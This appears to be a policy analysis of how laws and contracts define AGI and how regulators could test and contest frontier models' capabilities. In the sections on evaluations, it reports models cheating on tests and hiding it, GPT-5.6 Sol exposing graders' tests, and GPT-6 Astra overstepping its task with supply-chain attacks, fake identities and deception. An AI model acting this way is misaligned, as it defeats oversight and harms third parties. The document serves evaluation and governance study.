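A capability threshold in a frontier framework describes something that could hurt people, so it suggests safeguards. If a model can help make a biological weapon, for example, its developer can block certain biology questions and guard the weights more closely. A finding that a model is AGI doesn't suggest any particular safeguard, because being good at many things isn't in itself harmful.

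A model can also be dangerous without being general. The hypothetical model trained with 6×10^24 operations might be expert at attacking computer networks but mediocre at accounting, law and most other office work. The outside tester could be right about its cyber abilities without the model qualifying as AGI.

A general threshold could still help prevent loss of control. A system better than people at planning, persuasion and research might be dangerous in ways nobody had thought to test, so lawmakers might want a rule based on broad ability. But the rule would also cover harmless systems, and an official would have to decide how broad the ability must be.

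EU law already regulates generality, but in a much weaker sense than AGI. The AI Act defines a general-purpose model partly by its "significant generality", and the models behind ordinary chatbots easily qualify. An AGI would presumably also belong in the systemic-risk class, but the Commission wouldn't have to call it AGI, and doing so would add no duties.

### Definitions in statutes and bills

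None of the laws covered in earlier sections makes a duty depend on AGI. The US defence authorisation act for 2026 created a Pentagon committee to plan for much more advanced AI, including AGI, but the committee makes policy for the department and has no power over developers. The four commitments in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence apply whether or not a company has built superintelligence.

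The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill on mandatory testing, defines artificial superintelligence as a system that has, or could easily be modified to have, three characteristics: it works autonomously for long periods towards broad goals, it matches or exceeds people in most areas, and it may be able to change itself in ways that could escape human control.

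However, the duty to take part in testing depends on the amount of computation used in training. The definition matters mainly for the Department of Energy's advice to Congress. According to CongressDocket, an online summary of bills, the department would help Congress assess the risks of superintelligence, and its recommendations, due within 360 days, could include nationalisation. The department might tell Congress that a model was close to superintelligence, but that advice would have no legal effect on the developer.

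The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would go much further. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced it on 3 September 2026, as MeriTalk reported. According to the summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a system would count as superintelligent in either of two ways:

- it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or someone could easily modify it to do so;
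- it is capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government.

A new cabinet-level agency, advised by a board of experts, would enforce the ban and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. It would presumably have to decide which systems met the definition, making it the first US authority with that power. A company that broke the ban would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", and individuals could get up to 20 years in prison.

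With penalties like these, the wording matters. The first test resembles common definitions of AGI more than what most people mean by superintelligence. It doesn't specify whether the model must match an average person or an expert, or how many tasks make a "broad range", so a prosecutor could argue that some models already on sale qualify. The second test is about a danger, so it is closer to the thresholds in developers' own frameworks, but safely checking whether a model meets it would be very hard.

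The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might rule on AGI indirectly. If a company advertised its product as AGI, the agency could treat that as a factual claim and demand evidence, as it did when Workado exaggerated the accuracy of its detection tool. The company would probably answer that calling a product AGI is an opinion, since experts disagree about what the term means. Even if the FTC won, it would only have shown that the company claimed too much.

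### The OpenAI and Microsoft clause

OpenAI wanted to sell its technology without giving a commercial partner permanent rights to its most powerful systems, so it and Microsoft agreed that Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end once OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces the arrangement to 2019, when OpenAI planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft.

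OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is reasonable as a statement of purpose, but billions of dollars could depend on how words like "most" are interpreted. Documents that OpenAI gave to investors reportedly contained a more concrete test from a 2023 agreement with Microsoft. OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total.

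Profits are easier to check than intelligence, but the test depended on the *ability* to generate them, so the two companies could still have disagreed about a profit forecast. The test also had little to do with generality. A single very successful product might earn $100 billion, and a system that could do almost any job might earn nothing if OpenAI gave it away.

Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, according to Fortune (2025). Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion and could have lost its rights if OpenAI announced AGI, which gave OpenAI an incentive to decide early. Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* described a dispute as almost inevitable because the trigger for ending those rights was unclear and so much money was at stake.

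On 28 October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft changed the process for declaring AGI. Under the terms OpenAI (2025) announced, an independent expert panel would verify any declaration. A declaration would also have less effect than before, because Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, including models developed after AGI.

In February 2026, the companies confirmed that the definition and the process were unchanged. They amended the agreement again on 27 April, and the announcement by OpenAI (2026) doesn't mention AGI or the panel. The two sets of terms compare as follows:

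| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, non-exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
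| Selling access to OpenAI's models through an API | Mostly limited to Microsoft's Azure cloud until AGI | Any cloud provider |

The payments now continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concluded from this that the AGI clause was no longer in effect, and the news report *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* says the phrase appears to refer to the clause. Both are probably right, but the full contract isn't public, so Microsoft's research rights might still depend on the panel.

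### A panel that could only refuse

While the October terms applied, the panel could overrule an OpenAI declaration of AGI, which no regulator can do. If the panel disagreed with the declaration, it would not have ended the payments or Microsoft's research rights. This power came from the two companies' consent. Courts generally hold parties to an expert's decision that they agreed in advance to accept, so neither company would have needed a statute defining AGI to enforce the panel's decision.

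The panel mainly protected Microsoft. The revenue share was 20%, or $2 billion on every $10 billion of revenue, according to the news report on the April amendment. A premature declaration could have saved OpenAI billions of dollars a year at Microsoft's expense. The panel also helped OpenAI somewhat, because a declaration verified by independent experts would have been much harder for Microsoft to challenge in court.

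This arrangement did little for the public. The panel acted only after OpenAI declared AGI, so under the announced terms it could not make the finding itself if OpenAI built AGI and didn't declare it. Safety regulators usually worry that a developer will understate what its model can do, and a panel that can only reject claims of great ability wouldn't help them with that.

The companies also did not publish the panel's membership, tests or procedure for handling disagreements. OpenAI does not appear to have declared AGI under the contract, so the panel probably never had to decide anything.

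A government could copy the idea in its own contracts, for example by buying a model on condition that independent experts can decide that it has crossed a cyber capability threshold, even if the developer disagrees. The condition would bind only developers that chose to sell to the government.

Even these two companies didn't rely entirely on expert judgment. Like legislators, they also set compute thresholds, which both sides could check. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before OpenAI declared it, the October terms would have subjected Microsoft's models to thresholds far above the size of the leading systems of the time.

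### Musk's request for a court finding

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later left, sued the company in a California state court in early 2024, alleging that it had abandoned its founding mission. Among other things, he asked the court for "a judicial determination that GPT-4 constitutes Artificial General Intelligence" and was therefore outside Microsoft's licence, according to Freethink's *Elon Musk sues OpenAI and claims it has achieved AGI*.

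He withdrew that suit on 11 June 2024, the day before a hearing, and kept the right to sue again, as Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk Chooses to Abandon Suit Against OpenAI, Sam Altman* (2024) reported. In August he filed a new suit in federal court. He asked the judge to cancel Microsoft's licence or, if the licence was valid, to find that GPT-4, two later versions of it and OpenAI's other next-generation language models were AGI.

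Musk, Zilis and X.AI Corp.'s *Verified First Amended Complaint* (2024), filed on 14 November, dropped that request for a finding on AGI after about three months. Its 26 claims included fraud, breach of contract and antitrust violations.

Musk would have had a difficult case. He wasn't a party to the licence, so he would first have had to show that he had the right to ask a court to interpret it. The result might have depended on whose definition the court used. GPT-4 clearly didn't outperform people at most economically valuable work, so it didn't meet the definition in OpenAI's charter. But Freethink notes that a Google DeepMind paper had classed several chatbots of the time, including ChatGPT, as "Emerging" AGI, the lowest level on its scale. Musk could have cited that as evidence that AGI already existed, although the paper placed no model above that level.

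The rest of the case went to trial in 2026. A nine-person advisory jury considered claims that OpenAI and its co-founders breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that on 18 May, after deliberating for about two hours, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict. The jury did not rule on the merits of Musk's complaint (Fortune, 2026).

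The jury found that any harm to Musk had occurred before cut-off dates ranging from August 2021 to August 2022, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so a request about that model might not have failed for the same reason. Musk promised to appeal, but he had dropped the AGI request long before the trial, so winning the appeal wouldn't by itself bring it back.

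### Why a benchmark wouldn't settle it

Lawmakers who wanted a clearer definition of AGI could tie it to a benchmark. For example, a statute could count a model as AGI if it scored at least 90% on a certain test of unfamiliar puzzles.

A new model might score 60% with the testing organisation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, but 95% with a harness that its developer designed to help the model keep track of long tasks.

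The model would fall 30 points short with the standard harness and pass with the other. Both scores could be accurate, because they measure different things. A standard harness is fairer for comparing models from different companies, while a harness built for one model better shows what that model can do when people use it with good software. A regulator worried about the model's effects would probably care more about the latter. The higher score also seems more relevant under the Sanders-Casar definition, which includes systems that someone could "easily" modify to reach human level.

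Lawmakers could specify the harness, but they would still have to justify using this test. Solving every puzzle doesn't show that a model can run a business or treat a patient. Developers would also keep improving their models, so a benchmark that was difficult when the law passed might soon be too easy to be useful.

The panel could have faced the same difficulty under the October 2025 terms. If the imagined model had been OpenAI's, the company could have declared AGI and cited the higher score, and Microsoft could have disputed the claim by citing the lower one. If the contract still used the reported $100 billion profit test, neither score would have determined whether the model qualified as AGI.

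## What a regulator needs to prove a developer wrong

A regulator with the legal power to restrict a model still has to find out what the model can do, and defend its finding if the developer objects. The developer holds most of the evidence, and tests are much better at showing that a model has a dangerous ability than that it lacks one.

### What an evaluator needs to see

Most outside evaluators send a model tasks through an interface and read its responses. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol this way in June 2026. METR (2026) reports that OpenAI also supplied a "railfree" version of the model, the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out while working), advice on setting up the software around the model, and answers to questions about risk.

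An evaluator who has the weights can also train the model to stop refusing, or train it further on the task that worries them, as a thief could with a stolen copy. But they must then protect their copy and have a lot of hardware to run it. Working on the developer's premises solves both problems, though the evaluator then depends on the developer's cooperation.

Tests run with the safeguards off measure what the model itself can do, which is the relevant fact for a capability threshold. An order restricting a release depends more on what a customer could get out of the product, which tests measure with the safeguards on. The June dispute over Anthropic's Fable 5 was mostly about whether the safeguards worked.

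A regulator that demands a model without safeguards needs a secure place to test it, because such testing can be dangerous. The UK's AISI ran one cyber challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, an AI agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber classifiers disabled.

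Training-compute records are easier to check. Suppose the developer of the hypothetical model used 10,000 chips that could each perform 10^15 operations a second, and achieved 40% of that speed in practice. Together the chips would perform 4×10^18 operations a second, so the model's 6×10^24 training operations should have taken about 17 days. If electricity records showed the chips running at full load for a month, an official could suspect that the training had passed the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, unless the developer could show that it had used the extra time for something else.

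The developer's test results are often the best evidence, because its staff know the model and have usually tried many test set-ups. A regulator would want the logs of every attempt, including those the developer left out of its published report.

### Access rights and internal use

Of the laws in force, the EU AI Act gives officials the best access, because the Commission can test a model itself. Under California's SB 53, state officials receive reports but have no right to test models, though the Attorney General can subpoena documents under other state law. Export law lets the Commerce Department inspect a company's records but gives it no express right to test a model.

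The FRONTIER Act would give access mainly to licensed verifiers rather than officials. The Under Secretary of Commerce could read a verifier's unredacted report and supporting materials. The U.S. House text would also let the Under Secretary order a new assessment to reproduce an earlier finding. But the bill does not clearly give officials the right to run their own tests.

The laws differ more on models that developers use only internally. These models can still harm outsiders, as happened when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

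| | Does it cover a model used only internally? | Can officials stop that use? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Only in some cases | Unclear |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, above 10^26 operations, mainly through planning and reporting duties | No express power |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Yes, above 10^26 operations | Yes, if it presents an imminent catastrophic risk |
| US export law | Only if foreign nationals get access to controlled technology or it leaves the country | Only for that access or transfer |

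The EU Act's preamble excludes models used for purely internal processes that aren't essential for providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. If a company used an unreleased model to write most of the code for its products, a court might well consider that use essential. It is uncertain whether the European Commission can demand access to internal-only models, but in its November call for experts it asked whether embedded evaluators should have access to these models and to internal deployment logs.

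SB 53 requires a large developer to explain how it manages catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of those risks, normally every three months. Under the FRONTIER Act, an outside verifier would check internal use as well as releases. Export law differs from both because it depends on who has access to the model, not on how dangerous the model is.

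### Why a failed test proves little

If a model breaks into a test network, that shows it has the ability, but a failure doesn't show that it lacks the ability, because the evaluator may have given it poor tools, unclear instructions or too little time. AISI's simulated networks can't show whether a model failed because it lacks hacking skill or because it can't sustain a long plan, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

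Getting a model's best performance, which evaluators call "elicitation", can greatly change a test's result. AISI found that raising the limit on an agent's computation during a test changed the agent's measured capability. AISI also pointed out that capability can jump without a new model release. A newer version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview solved one of AISI's simulated networks in 3 of 10 attempts, although no model had solved it before.

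A negative result can quickly become outdated, as GPT-6 Astra shows. In September, the security firm Irregular saw no successful attack by Astra on a fully hardened target. On 1 December, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted route for an attacker. AISI had spent five months building the network and expected no model released in 2026 to break it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, but Astra succeeded in every run it completed, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in all 12 attempts.

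The conditions favoured the models. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that nobody was defending the network, that some standard Windows protections were off, and that a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. So the result doesn't necessarily contradict Irregular's. But an official who had cleared Astra in September because nobody had seen it beat a hardened target would have had to reconsider three months later.

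Repeating a test reduces uncertainty about a model's success rate, but slowly. If a model fails 10 independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level, because a model with that rate fails 10 times in a row about 5% of the time (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05). To show that the rate is below 1%, an evaluator needs about 300 consecutive failures. Astra's median success on Zero Energy cost $429, so 300 attempts at that price would cost about $129,000. A government could afford this, but it would learn only that the model fails with that set-up.

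The choice of test also affects how far apart two models seem. On one set of long cyber scenarios in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra succeeded 59% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 27%. On the firm's shorter network-attack challenges, the scores were 100% and 94%. A developer arguing that its model is no more dangerous than one already on sale would prefer to cite the shorter challenges.

A successful run can also mislead, because models sometimes cheat. Every model AISI checked for cheating attempted it, and the models didn't reliably disclose it when asked. GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. An evaluator therefore has to read the record of a successful run before relying on the result.

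Cheating is easier to deal with than weak elicitation, however. If a model produces what looks like a working attack, someone else can run it to check. OpenAI based its finding that Astra was Critical largely on attacks of this kind. Nobody can check a failure this way, so a finding that a model is above a threshold is usually easier to defend than one that it is below.

This would favour the outside tester in the dispute over the hypothetical model. The tester gave the model better tools and more time, and if the resulting attack was genuine, it isn't refuted by the developer's failure to produce one in its own tests. The developer would do better to argue about the threshold, for instance by claiming it was meant to describe the model with ordinary tools.

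Lawmakers could instead make the developer prove that its model is safe. When OpenAI could not rule out Critical capability in August, it tightened its controls without waiting for proof. But a statute that restricted every model whose danger nobody could rule out might cover almost all the leading ones, so it would need to specify how much testing is enough. AISI's 2024 template for arguing that a system lacks offensive cyber capabilities could be a starting point.

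### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a result can depend on one scoring rule. METR gave the model over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. From the results, METR estimated the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time.

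GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it hid code in its early submissions to reveal the tests that METR would use to mark its work. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
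|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None reported |

METR didn't consider any of these figures robust. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond what its tasks can reliably measure.

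If a statute set the threshold at 50 hours, the developer could cite 11.3 hours and the regulator could cite 270, both from the same runs. A court might prefer 11.3 because METR scores other models that way. But that method counts cheating as failure, which can understate a model's ability, since a model that cheated might also have been able to do the task honestly. The results would justify ordering more tests but would be weak evidence for a finding either way.

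METR didn't believe that GPT-5.6 Sol met OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this conclusion on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That seems reasonable, but an authority that adopted the conclusion would be relying partly on the developer's own numbers.

OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR did not change its conclusions as a result, but it acknowledged that OpenAI had the legal right to block any that depended on non-public information, and it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A regulator would want evaluators who could report to it without the developer's permission.

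### Simulated attacks by GPT-6 Astra

AISI's pre-release tests of Astra, by contrast, measured what the model did without being asked. In a simulation with Astra's cyber classifiers switched off, AISI checked whether the model would go outside the scope of its task to carry out a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people rely on. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

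Astra invented identities to deceive software developers, and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It often asked for permission first, received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval. AISI then rewrote the instructions to make clear that only listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets.

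OpenAI's safety overview, by contrast, reports that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions in the company's alignment evaluations. AISI and OpenAI could both be right, because they tested different situations. But a regulator deciding whether Astra was likely to stay within its limits would have to weigh a public body's evidence against the developer's. OpenAI has since added a caution to Astra's system card that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in every setting.

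AISI's 29.2% result wouldn't by itself show that Astra had crossed a cyber threshold, because capability thresholds usually concern what a model can do, not what it tends to do. It would be better evidence for an order requiring isolation and monitoring, which AISI suggested might be needed. The case for withdrawing the public version would be weaker, since OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block such attacks. For internal use, the result would matter most if OpenAI's staff worked with versions that lacked those safeguards.

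AISI considered the test's main limitation to be that Astra may have detected that it was in a simulation. This could bias the result in either direction, because a model might attack more freely given signs that nobody can get hurt, or behave better given signs that it is being watched.

An authority would also have to connect the result to its own legal test. The European Commission would have to repeat the evaluation, or commission its own, before requesting safeguards based on the result. Under the FRONTIER Act, the US Secretary of Commerce would have to explain how simulated attacks on software projects could lead to a catastrophe on the scale the bill requires.

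### Who has to prove what

When the evidence is as uncertain as METR's, the outcome may depend on who has the burden of proof.

| Decision | Who has the burden | What they must show |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a model above 10^25 operations from the EU's systemic-risk class | Provider | The model exceptionally presents no systemic risk |
| Adding a model below 10^25 operations to that class | Commission | Its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models |
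| EU fine | Commission | An intentional or negligent breach, or refusal to cooperate |
| US export letter | Nobody, before it takes effect; then the company, in court | The department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution |
| SB 53 penalty | Attorney General, though the developer probably has to prove good faith | A violation |
| FRONTIER Act emergency order | Secretary of Commerce | Adequate evidence of imminent catastrophic risk |

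The same ambiguous test could therefore stop an EU provider from leaving the systemic-risk class and stop the California Attorney General from proving that a developer broke its framework.

Courts also defer more to an agency's technical findings than to a plaintiff's. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), the US Supreme Court told judges to be especially deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. But an agency still needs some evidence. In 1980, the court threw out a workplace limit on benzene exposure because the government hadn't first found that existing levels posed a significant risk, although the main opinion didn't demand scientific certainty.

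EU law is similar. In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the court upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed despite scientific uncertainty, but held that a purely hypothetical risk isn't enough to justify a ban. A reproducible attack by a model would clearly show more than a hypothetical risk, but a lack of proof that the model is harmless probably wouldn't.

An Attorney General suing under SB 53 gets less help, because the judge has no agency finding to defer to and would have to weigh the two sides' experts. In *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012), California's Supreme Court also told trial judges to exclude speculative expert opinion. Evidence that was good enough for an emergency order might therefore not be enough to win an ordinary lawsuit.

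Defending a finding may also damage the test. The developer needs to see enough of the test to challenge the finding, but if the questions leak, later models may be trained on them. Courts can allow only outside lawyers and experts to see the test. That would be harder with the National Security Agency's benchmarks, which are classified.

### Slow decisions and fast releases

A lawsuit in California or in the EU's General Court would probably take more than a year, by which time most customers would have moved to a newer model. OpenAI, for example, began a limited release of GPT-5.6 in late June 2026 and released GPT-6 Astra ten weeks later. By 1 December, AISI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra.

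Emergency powers can be used much faster, but they often require less proof, as the export order against Anthropic showed. The FRONTIER Act would allow up to 45 days between a provisional order and a final one, which is enough time to run existing tests but not to build a new test like Zero Energy. So a regulator would need its tests and methods ready before the dispute began.

The regulator would also need to keep its findings up to date. The FRONTIER Act would give a verifier seven days to report after deciding that new information or a new capability had invalidated its earlier assessment. This would help with models that improve between releases, although somebody would still have to notice the improvement.

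### Who should make the finding?

One argument for leaving the finding to developers is that they know their models best. A developer's staff know how they trained the model and how to get its best performance, and METR needed OpenAI's scores to reach a conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers can also act quickly, as OpenAI did with Astra in August, while a public authority would have had to obtain the results first.

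Political misuse is the harder objection to answer. The blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026) reports that on 1 September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Axios that "we trust Anthropic" because the company had "done what we asked". Two days later, a senior Pentagon official said Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk. The quoted remarks were about the company's conduct and didn't mention its models' capabilities. If officials like these could make binding capability findings, a developer might reasonably fear that its rating would depend on its obedience.

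The case for outside authority is that developers have a conflict of interest and other people bear much of the risk. A developer earns money by releasing a model and may lose customers to a rival if it waits. Hugging Face never agreed to take part in OpenAI's cyber test, nor did the Australian government invite an OpenAI agent into its health website. Victims can sue afterwards, but no company could fully compensate them for a large enough disaster.

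Developers sometimes report bad news about their own models. OpenAI placed Astra at Critical, and METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had found and shared incidents of misbehaviour by GPT-5.6 Sol. But relying on developers to keep doing this is risky when an honest finding would be very expensive. METR also warned that if future models showed fewer signs of misbehaviour, they might have learned to evade detection.

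Researchers disagree about what regulators could do well. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) doubt that the law should depend mainly on a model's properties, because a system's abilities increasingly come from the software and computing power around the model, and because an agency may struggle to keep legal criteria up to date. They would instead regulate companies that spend above a certain amount on AI, focusing on how those companies work. Dean Ball later joined the White House's science office.

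A regulator can probably judge whether a company tested carefully more easily than whether its result is correct. But a careful company can still get the wrong result, and then somebody has to decide whether to believe the company or the evidence against it. A spending threshold could also miss a small company with a dangerous model.

Martino Lena thinks it is too optimistic to expect regulators to set fixed safety standards. She proposes that the EU's AI Office publish a list of the points where developers make value judgments, such as how to score a refusal, and have each company explain its choices. Officials could then compare companies and question the ones that stood out. This would make a weak finding easier to spot, but it wouldn't give officials a correct one to replace it.

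AISI's record suggests that a government can acquire the necessary skill. It built a demanding cyber test and found behaviour in Astra that wasn't apparent from OpenAI's overall results. But it badly underestimated how quickly models would beat that test, and agents in another of its tests attacked real targets. Nobody in the UK yet has the legal power to act on its results.

Proving that a model has a dangerous ability is different from proving that it lacks one, so the work could be divided between developers and an authority. Developers could keep making the first finding, since they have the model earliest. The authority could then raise the capability level they found if an independent tester demonstrated a dangerous ability and someone else reproduced it, unless the developer could explain why the demonstration didn't count. Technical experts whom ministers can't easily dismiss could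 make the authority's finding, while a separate official decided whether to restrict the model. This would limit political favouritism, but it would only work if the testers had access to the model in time.
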